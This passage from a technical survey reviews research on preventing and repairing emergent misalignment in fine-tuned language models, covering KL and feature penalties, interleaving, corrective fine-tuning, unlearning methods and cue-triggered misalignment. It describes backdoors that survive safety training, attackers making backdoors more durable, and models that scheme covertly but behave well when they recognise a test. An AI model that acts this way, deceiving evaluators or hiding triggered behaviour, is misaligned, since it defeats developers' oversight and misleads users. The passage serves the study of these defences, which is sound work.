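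$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_z \big[\ln P(z) - \ln Q(z)\big]\,P(z)$$

where $P$ is the new model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the trusted model's.

Suppose the trusted model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, and fine-tuning raises this to 20%. Treating all the other answers as one group, the divergence is

$$0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.01} + 0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.99} \approx 0.60 - 0.17 = 0.43 \text{ nats}$$

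If the training data contain the bad answer, the same change lowers the ordinary loss by $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so it still lowers the total loss. The total loss is lowest when the bad answer has a probability of about 28% with $\lambda = 1$, or 99.6% with $\lambda = 0.1$. The strength that works in practice also depends on how the software adds up the penalty over tokens, so developers have to find it by experiment.

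A KL penalty measures how far a model's output probabilities move from those of a trusted model, but not whether the change is harmful. Raising the probability of a correct answer that the trusted model had not learned therefore incurs the same penalty as raising the probability of an equally unlikely harmful answer by the same amount.

An alternative is to penalise the distance between the two models' activations:

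$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_\theta$ collects the new model's activations at selected layers and $x_{\theta_0}$ the trusted model's on the same text. This method, called LDIFS, comes from *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). In experiments on image models there, the weights moved further than under a penalty on weight changes, but the activations stayed closer to the original. They stayed close even on image datasets that the penalty had not covered.

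### Why training prefers broad misalignment

Weight decay helped in the addition task because the wanted solution needed smaller weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that in emergent misalignment the unwanted solution needs smaller weights. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

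The researchers next tried to produce a model that misbehaved only on medical questions. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, eliminating general misalignment took twelve good examples for every bad one, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. A KL penalty worked much better. They computed it only on questions about other subjects, which left the model free to change its medical answers. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

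With both kinds of model in hand, they could ask why ordinary training produces the broad kind. They rescaled each model's fine-tuned parameters to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical data. The broad solution usually reached its best loss at a smaller parameter norm (the overall size of the change to the model), and that loss was lower. To measure stability, they mixed noise into the fine-tuned parameters $x$:

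$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is perpendicular to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. At every level of noise, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.

It is odd that a model that gives bad advice on every subject fits bad medical advice better than a model that gives bad advice only on medicine. One possible explanation is that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions first, and occasional failures can raise its average loss a lot. For example, if it gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognises the subject, but 0.001 in the 5% of cases where it does not, its average loss is about 0.45. A model that always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22. However, a modern model should easily tell medical questions from others, and nobody has yet shown that such failures account for the difference.

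When Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data, the narrow models became broadly misaligned. The narrow solution was therefore stable only under the penalty. Weight decay would presumably push the models further toward the broad solution, since it has the smaller norm.

A weak penalty can also make a model look better aligned than it is. Some models trained with one gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. These models had learned the broad solution, but too weakly for it to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty passed the same check. The check requires no further training and would be worth adding to the tests for any fine-tuned adapter.

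### Five defences on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues compared the two drift penalties with preventative steering, inoculation prompting and interleaving. They considered the case of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and can't inspect every dataset closely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. A language model scored the answers to 24 general questions for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

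They also checked whether the model still learned the narrow task, even if the task was unpleasant. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets. "Selected" interleaving uses examples chosen by a method described below. Both kinds of interleaving add 5% to the data.

| Defence | General misalignment | Misaligned answers within the trained subject | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
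| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation distance (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The activation penalty had almost no effect, and changing its strength made little difference. One likely reason is that misalignment depends on a few influential directions, so a small movement along them can change behaviour a lot while adding little to the total distance being penalised. The KL penalty and steering were effective but, on average, roughly halved learning of the narrow task. Interleaving was the only effective defence that left this learning intact.

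Kaczér and colleagues then tested for side effects on three harmless tasks. In the first, the model simplified algebraic expressions in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0–1%, the same as before training. No other defence seriously impaired learning on this task.

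The second task was answering questions in Faroese, which the model could not do at all beforehand. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6%, the KL penalty to 44.6% and steering to 48.8%. A KL penalty therefore does not always stop a model from learning an unfamiliar task. This may be because Faroese mostly adds to what the trusted model has learned, whereas swapping the meaning of a plus sign contradicts its confident predictions.

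The third task used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence, and by about as much with interleaving or inoculation. Steering at the strength used in the main experiment lowered accuracy to 38%. The KL penalty gave accuracies of 88%, 78% and 61% at $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, so the strongest penalty left the model slightly worse than before training.

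### Choosing the examples to interleave

Random benign examples reduced misalignment, but adding more of them made the model's answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore looked for examples that would do more good in small numbers:

1. Fine-tune several models to be misaligned, using harmful datasets other than the one to defend against.
2. For each candidate example $d$ in a general instruction dataset, compute its loss under the aligned model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d)$, and its average loss under the misaligned ones, $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d)$.
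3. Rank the examples by the relative gap

$$s_d = \frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

4. Discard refusals, then mix the top examples evenly into the fine-tuning data.

The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops examples with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, an example with a loss of 1.2 under the misaligned model and 0.8 under the aligned model scores 0.5, while one with losses of 0.84 and 0.8 scores 0.05. The misaligned model predicts the first answer much less well, so becoming misaligned would noticeably raise the training loss if that example were in the training data. The second example would do little to encourage or discourage misalignment. In Soligo and colleagues' terms, well-chosen examples reduce the broad solution's advantage in loss.

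Step 4 matters because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests, which puts refusals near the top of the ranking. Keeping the refusals made answers to general questions less coherent.

Kaczér and colleagues consider this the best defence overall. It cut general misalignment by 94% and preserved learning on every task. It needed only 5% more data and one round of scoring, which a company could reuse for all its customers. It also worked on insecure code when the misaligned models had been trained only on legal, medical and security advice.

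The evidence for selecting examples is weaker in the larger model tested, Qwen2.5-32B. With 5% added data, general misalignment averaged 4.5% for selected examples and 5.2% for random ones, against 30.3% with no defence, and coherence was about the same. Selection did clearly better only with 50% added data. Every score in these comparisons comes from a single training run.

Interleaving a model's reports about itself may work better still. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), interleaving these reports when fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences reduced misalignment more than benign instructions or inoculation did, although the highest setting required 50% more examples.

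### How the test changes the apparent benefit

Researchers disagree about whether interleaving prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* studies the disagreement using the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 and attributes much of it to the evaluation. The standard questions are short, and lengthening them changed the measured misalignment substantially. No single property of the interleaved data explained the conflicting results.

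This is a problem for the five-way comparison, which used the standard questions. A defence could look good because its benign examples resemble short general questions, while longer prompts would still bring out the misalignment. The ranking might hold across prompts of several lengths, but that isn't a safe assumption. The same paper identifies a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a set of benign examples will work. Rewriting examples to fall inside this region substantially reduced misalignment at both sizes, so where the data falls in the activations seems to matter as well as its content.

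The standard evaluation can also raise false alarms. *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the evaluation flagged a small Qwen model after fine-tuning on several ordinary, harmless datasets. Kaczér and colleagues found a similar, smaller effect in their own control, where a model trained on *secure* code gave misaligned answers 1.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for insecure code. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between defences on that dataset therefore mean very little.

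Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained with benign data mixed in can also score low for misalignment on general questions, yet become misaligned again when given the right cue.

### When a penalty blocks wanted learning

A KL penalty interferes with training when the model must learn answers that are very unlikely under the trusted model. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data, which maximised this conflict because the penalty discouraged the answers the model was supposed to learn. Soligo and colleagues avoided the conflict by computing the penalty on data about other subjects.

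A comparison of seven methods also supports the second approach. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of good behaviour. Adding these examples to the training data did not prevent broad misalignment, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it hurt performance on the medical task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better trade-off than more sophisticated methods.

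The advantage over plain mixing is a little surprising, because the two are closely related. If the added answers come from the trusted model itself, then the new model's expected loss on them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[-\log P(z)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel P) + \text{a constant}$$

so training on them *is* a KL penalty, with the two models in the opposite order. In the seven-method comparison, the good answers came from elsewhere, which probably explains part of the gap. Kaczér and colleagues did try interleaving the original model's own answers. Coherence improved compared with random examples, but general misalignment was about the same, at 1.9% instead of 2.2%.

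Developers also have to compute the penalty on questions that cover the behaviour they want to protect. In a second experiment from the seven-method comparison, a small model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which users always proposed correct answers. It became better at the mathematics but also began to agree with wrong answers. Only examples of correcting users about divisors stopped it agreeing with wrong divisors; examples about capital cities did not.

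Developers can also vary the penalty over time. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) used this method against subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits that occurred with the owl-loving model's number lists. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it solve mathematics problems, and removed any solution that mentioned the animal. Students trained on the remaining solutions became more likely to name that animal as their favourite. To counter this, the researchers kept the KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes over the data, then reduced it steadily to zero.

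Averaged over five models, the probability of naming the animal rose by 0.85 percentage points with the penalty and 3.32 without it, while mathematics scores rose by 22.2 points with it and 23.0 without. Llama-3-8B had a much larger gap in mathematics, gaining 7.3 points less with the penalty. When Yanagisawa and colleagues gradually weakened a constant penalty, mathematics improved first and levelled off while the trait was still growing, which suggests using a penalty of moderate strength. Applying the penalty only at the start worked better than a constant penalty, and applying it only at the end worked worse.

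In contrast, Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment returned after they removed the penalty. The difference in training data probably explains the different results. Bad medical advice directly rewards broad misalignment throughout training. Solutions to mathematics problems carry only a faint trace of the teacher's animal preferences, and a student that has already learned the mathematics has little left to gain from learning that trace. An early penalty is therefore a reasonable choice for faint, incidental traits, but a developer whose data directly reward the unwanted behaviour should keep the penalty on until training ends.

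### Narrower penalties and ways around them

A penalty on a few internal features should interfere less with wanted learning than one on all predictions. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) penalised movement along a single trait direction only when it went beyond a permitted range. This cut the transfer of malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss on the main task.

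Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried the idea on emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in the model's 20th layer that could cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened and reduce it in a misaligned one when weakened, or the reverse. For a feature that promotes misalignment, with activation $z$ in the new model and $z_0$ in the original, the penalty is

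$$\lambda\,\max(0,\ z - z_0)^2$$

The penalty is zero unless a feature that promotes misalignment becomes more active than it was before training. For features that counteract misalignment, the penalty applies when they become less active. Features found using bad financial advice also worked for six other kinds of harmful data. On average, the penalty reduced general misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by only 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that this was a better trade-off than a KL penalty, inoculation or steering achieved.

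Those results come from one pass over the data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even with the penalty still applied. To find out how, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the 20th. Misalignment still came back, so its return did not require changes to those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the 20th layer's activations with the original model's as the trained model generated each token. They searched that layer again and found other features that could now produce the behaviour. Training had apparently moved the misalignment to neighbouring directions that the penalty did not cover.

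Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training, so a developer using such a penalty should repeat the search for features at later checkpoints. Readings from the original 20 features would not show that the model had become misaligned, because the penalty keeps them low either way.

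## Fine-tuning after the structure has formed

Penalties and interleaved examples must be used during the run that would otherwise create the problem. Developers often discover a problem only afterwards, when repeating the run would cost too much. They usually try to repair it with more fine-tuning, either on examples of good behaviour or, for unwanted knowledge, with an objective meant to erase it. A few dozen steps can be enough to remove the problem from a model's test results. Researchers first used very small models to study whether those steps also change what produced the bad results.

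### The wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small language models on artificial tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version, nearly all the counting questions were about a's. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count b's, often on strings that contained exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a model could get the right answer by learning to count b's or by still counting a's and adding one.

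After this fine-tuning, the models did badly on questions about a, as if they had lost the skill. But a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. The team then searched for neurons whose removal would improve those answers, and deleting only 5 to 15 of them restored the old skill and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call the small computation that fine-tuning added a "wrapper".

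They also ran relearning tests. The most realistic used models that write short stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the strongest of three deletion procedures and for a control model whose pretraining data had no twists.

| Retraining steps | Twists deleted, larger learning rate | Twists deleted, smaller learning rate | No twists in pretraining |
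|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

All three models start at 12%, so the deletion would look perfect in a test of behaviour alone. The treated models then relearn faster than the control. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, but the losses also suggest faster relearning. The treated models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

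### When fine-tuning changes the mechanism

Fine-tuning can also have outcomes other than a wrapper. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on data in which most images contained a small box whose position indicated the correct class. The classifiers came to rely on this shortcut. The researchers then fine-tuned them on images without boxes and tested whether they still relied on the box.

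They compared the models before and after fine-tuning by mixing their parameters:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from the first model to the second. There is a barrier between them if the loss at some point along the way is higher than a linear interpolation of the two models' own losses. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if there is a barrier even after allowing for reordering of neurons, which changes a network's parameters but not what it computes, the two models must use different mechanisms, meaning that they depend on different features of the image. They prove this for a simplified case and support it with experiments. Two models with no barrier between them can still use different mechanisms.

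Fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates usually produced no barrier, and the models kept using the box. A large learning rate changed the mechanism, but it may also damage useful features from pretraining. The mechanism also changed when the box had given away the class in every training image. Those classifiers had learned nothing else about the images, so they had no other features to reuse.

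The team then designed a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates a barrier. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images. The first raises the loss on images with boxes, up to a set limit, at random points along the line between the original model and the one being fine-tuned. The second brings the average activations for images with and without boxes closer together. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for models that had seen boxes in 80% of their original training images.

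| Method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Correct box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Barrier method | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

The three models perform similarly on clean images, and only the altered images show that the first two still follow the box. A model that ignores the box should score about 10% in the last column, since there are ten classes. The barrier method was less successful on a dataset with 100 classes, where the box still raised accuracy from 34.6% to 69.3%. It also requires examples with and without the shortcut, so a developer has to know what the shortcut is, which is difficult when the problem is a vague harmful disposition in a language model.

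### Correcting emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried ordinary corrective fine-tuning on the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5%.

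In wider tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct examples from the original subject come closer to reversing the harmful training, while examples from another subject mainly stop it from generalising. A developer who can identify the bad data should therefore write corrections for the same kind of task.

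We would also expect recovery in 35 steps if the correction were only a wrapper around the unwanted structure. *An Emergent Mirage* traced most of one apparent recovery to a difference in response length, and Dubiński and colleagues found that the right cue could still bring back some misalignment after fine-tuning on 10,000 benign examples. Fast recovery is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning has changed the underlying structure.

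Repair is complicated because an aligned model already contains many of the features involved in misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in aligned models caused up to 62% of their answers to be misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their misalignment rates to near the original levels. A successful repair would therefore leave these features in the model and return them to their normal strength.

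Developers can measure that strength. Wang and colleagues tracked a "toxic persona" feature that became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored zero on the same test. After a repair, a developer could check that the feature's activity has returned to its level in the original model. Normal activity in any single feature doesn't rule out misalignment that works through others.

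### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour deliberately trained into a model so that a trigger in the prompt sets it off. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

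Backdoors can survive corrective fine-tuning, probably because when no corrective example contains the trigger, the loss hardly depends on what the model does when the trigger is present, so training does little to change that behavior. Developers can test for a backdoor they planted themselves, but they usually don't know the trigger for one they inherited.

The problem also affects models that developers obtain from others. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report that backdoors in coding agents can remain active through a developer's own fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning. The backdoors seemed more likely to survive when they were strong to begin with and their gradients were compatible with those of the benign training. An attacker can use this to make a backdoor more durable before releasing the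 model.

Safety training can even introduce a backdoor. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores them token by token. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), students with no backdoor learned from teachers that had one. The students gave fewer harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests, as intended, but they also acquired the backdoor. A developer who tested them only on ordinary harmful requests would have seen the improvement and missed the backdoor.

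### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train out scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason from written rules before it acts. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, this training reduced deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from about 13% to 0.4%, but the models often recognised that they were being tested, and this recognition itself made scheming less common.

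To see why this matters, suppose a model schemes with probability $p$ when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$(1-r)\,p$$

With $p = 13\%$ and $r = 0$, the measured rate is 13%. If training only made the model better at spotting tests, raising $r$ to 97%, the measured rate would fall to 0.4% even though the model would scheme as often as before in real use. On these assumptions, awareness could explain the whole improvement only if the trained models recognised nearly every test. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but we can't tell how much from the measured rate. Comparing scheming rates before and after training, using only cases that the models give no sign of recognising, would give better evidence, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

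### Automated repair of ten failures

AI agents can now search for repairs themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model on one chip for about half an hour per attempt, and read one another's results.

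Each attempt's score on each of three to five benchmarks was the share of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the model on a selection of its own outputs.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the gains extended beyond the benchmarks that the agents had optimised:

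- On a held-out benchmark, the top method beat the untreated model for every failure.
- In conversations of one, three and five turns with an AI auditor that invented new scenarios, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison.
- The methods also worked when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

These are good tests of how widely a repair generalises, but none is a relearning test, so they can't distinguish removing the structure from adding a wrapper that covers many situations. Chen and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real model would probably undergo next.

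Scores for following instructions fell after the repairs for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The pass-or-fail check on general ability did not show these drops. Because the samples were small, even the larger drops were within the margin of error.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on alignment in the auditor's conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. Because correcting one failure can worsen another, the researchers measured all ten failures together and rejected any solution that made one significantly worse.

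### Two objectives for unlearning knowledge

Examples of good behaviour are less useful for removing hazardous knowledge, because no good answer would teach a model to forget a fact. The simplest alternative is gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten. Its loss has no lower limit, so training keeps changing the model long after the text has become improbable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as catastrophic collapse, in which forgetting improves briefly and then the model starts to produce gibberish.

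Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO). It treats each target answer as the rejected one and leaves out the preferred answer. Let $r$ be the probability of the target answer $y$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model:

$$r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid q)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid q)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

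where $\beta$ is a positive setting. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Training therefore does little to further suppress answers that the model has already become much less likely to give. With a very small $\beta$, the weight stays close to 1 and the method behaves like gradient ascent.

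Zhang and colleagues tested negative preference optimization (NPO) on facts about 200 fictitious authors. Combined with ordinary training on retain data, it gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half or more of the authors, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. But the NPO loss depends only on the probability of particular answers, so it can be low even if the weights still encode the facts.

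RMU works on activations instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an early form of it, called CUT, which proceeds as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one layer.
2. Give the copy the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", followed by a hazardous topic. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a direction $h$ that stands for not knowing the topic.
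3. On target text $x_f$, train the model to shift its activations by $c$ times that direction.
4. On retain text $x_r$, train it to keep the activations it had.

With $M_\theta$ for the activations of the model in training and $M_0$ for those of the frozen copy, the full loss is

$$\lVert M_\theta(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert M_\theta(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain data. Updating three layers is enough, which makes the method cheap. The later version, RMU, keeps the two parts but pushes activations on target text towards a random direction, so it makes no attempt to imitate a novice.

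CUT lowered the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr's score on hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. For the larger Yi-34B, biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and broad knowledge from 72.9% to 69.0%. These are impressive results for a small amount of training, but the three changed layers look a lot like a wrapper around knowledge the model still has, and retraining quickly reversed RMU in relearning tests. Yoon and colleagues also cite work in which storing the weights at lower precision could reveal material a model had seemed to forget. Both objectives are best suited to a hosted model, where users can't access the weights.

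### Unlearning a behaviour before it appears

NPO can also target a habit that a model has not yet shown. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictitious characters, each with two traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models showed neither trait. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on the duck style alone, the models also began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It appeared in none when the models had not first been trained on the documents.

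Applying NPO to the second trait before the final fine-tuning kept that trait at 0% of answers for all three characters, and the models still learned the first trait. This is better evidence than a test straight after unlearning, because the second trait did not appear even after training that would otherwise have brought it out. It is weaker evidence than a relearning test, because the later fine-tuning never trained on the unwanted trait directly.

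The main difficulty is knowing what to unlearn. Hahm and colleagues knew the second trait because they had written the documents. Fine-tuning on other behaviours brought it out at most 10% of the time. Links between traits can also form a chain. When one set of documents linked A with B and another linked B with C, training on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of answers. Searching with prompts takes less compute because it needs no further training. Telling the models to show the first trait brought out the second in about half of their answers.

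### Side effects of unlearning refusals

Unlearning one behaviour can change others. A developer might use NPO to stop a security assistant from refusing questions about attacks. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used NPO to unlearn refusals in two 7-billion-parameter models, and measured refusals in seven areas. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals in Mistral reduced them from 67% to 6%, but also reduced refusals of general safety prompts from 94% to 64%. Unlearning the general safety refusals had much wider effects, as the table shows.

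| Model and treatment | Safety refusals (target) | Cybersecurity refusals | Bias refusals | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 94% | 67% | 96.5% | 59.1% |
| Mistral, unlearned | 37% | 10% | 39.5% | 58.0% |
| Mistral, unlearned with retain data | 41% | 69.5% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen, original | 98% | 93% | 100% | 71.7% |
| Qwen, unlearned | 18% | 13% | 62% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, unlearned with retain data | 16% | 55% | 70% | 70.2% |

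Broad knowledge hardly changed, so the usual check for side effects would have missed the damage. Adding examples of refusals from the other areas repaired much of the damage but not all of it. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers caused similar damage, so the problem isn't specific to unlearning.

Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, using the term more broadly than usual. They measure refusals, and a model can refuse less without having harmful aims. Qwen also refused far fewer *harmless* requests afterwards (10.5%, from 51.5%), which suggests that the training weakened refusal in general. The internal measurements fit this. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for safety overlapped with those for all the other areas, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mostly with the one for safety. Two interventions are too few to establish a rule, but developers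 could measure such overlaps beforehand to decide which areas need retain data.

### Repair or an earlier checkpoint

Instead of repairing a model, developers can return to a checkpoint saved before the problem began, fix the data and resume training. No one seems to have compared the two approaches directly in an experiment, so the choice depends on separate evidence about each.

An earlier checkpoint can't contain anything that the model learned later, but going back to it discards all the useful training since then. If a structure forms at step 9,000 of a 10,000-step run, going back means repeating only about 1,000 steps, so a fine-tuning repair would have to be very good to be worth the risk. If it forms at step 500, going back means repeating nearly the whole run.

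The hard part is working out when the structure formed, because it can form well before the behaviour appears. The toxic persona feature rose while misalignment scores were still zero, and the models trained on text about Ducky behaved normally until the later fine-tuning. A developer who goes back to the last checkpoint that passed the behavioural tests may therefore keep the cause of the problem. A checkpoint from before the suspect data entered training is safer. When nobody knows which data were responsible, measuring the model's internals and running short fine-tuning trials from several checkpoints can help to narrow down when the structure formed.

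A developer who would rather repair the model can still use the old checkpoint as a reference. If the repaired model shows the behaviour after 40 steps of a relearning test and the old checkpoint takes 400, the repair is a wrapper. If they take about the same number of steps, on several kinds of target data and at several learning rates, and the repaired model also passes tests with cues from the original training, the developer has a good case for keeping the repair. The checkpoint has had less training overall, which could itself affect how fast it learns, so a small difference means little.

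A wrapper may still be acceptable when the developer hosts the model, controls all later training and monitors its use. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is better if the developer plans to release the weights or do more reinforcement learning, or if the behaviour would be dangerous even when rare. A company that suspects a backdoor in a model it bought may have no clean checkpoint to return to. Since the buyer can't test for a trigger it doesn't know, starting again from a different base model would be safer than trying to train the backdoor out.

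## Traits that survive behind contextual cues

Interventions against misalignment can leave conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Developers may not know what triggers harmful behaviour even in a model they trained themselves, just as the buyer of a model with a planted backdoor may not. Dubiński and colleagues tested for conditional misalignment after three common interventions: mixing benign examples into the harmful data, fine-tuning on benign examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three lowered misalignment on the standard test questions, often to almost nothing, but the right cue could still bring some of it back.

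### Poisoned fish recipes

In their simplest experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had a language model write recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with one dangerous ingredient or step, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. One recipe for baked cod called for crushed oleander leaves, which are toxic. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were dangerous.

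The test used the eight questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment, plus a second version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. None of them asked for a recipe. After training on 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a bored user on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to a user who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. These are selected questions with 100 sampled answers each, so the percentages are rough.

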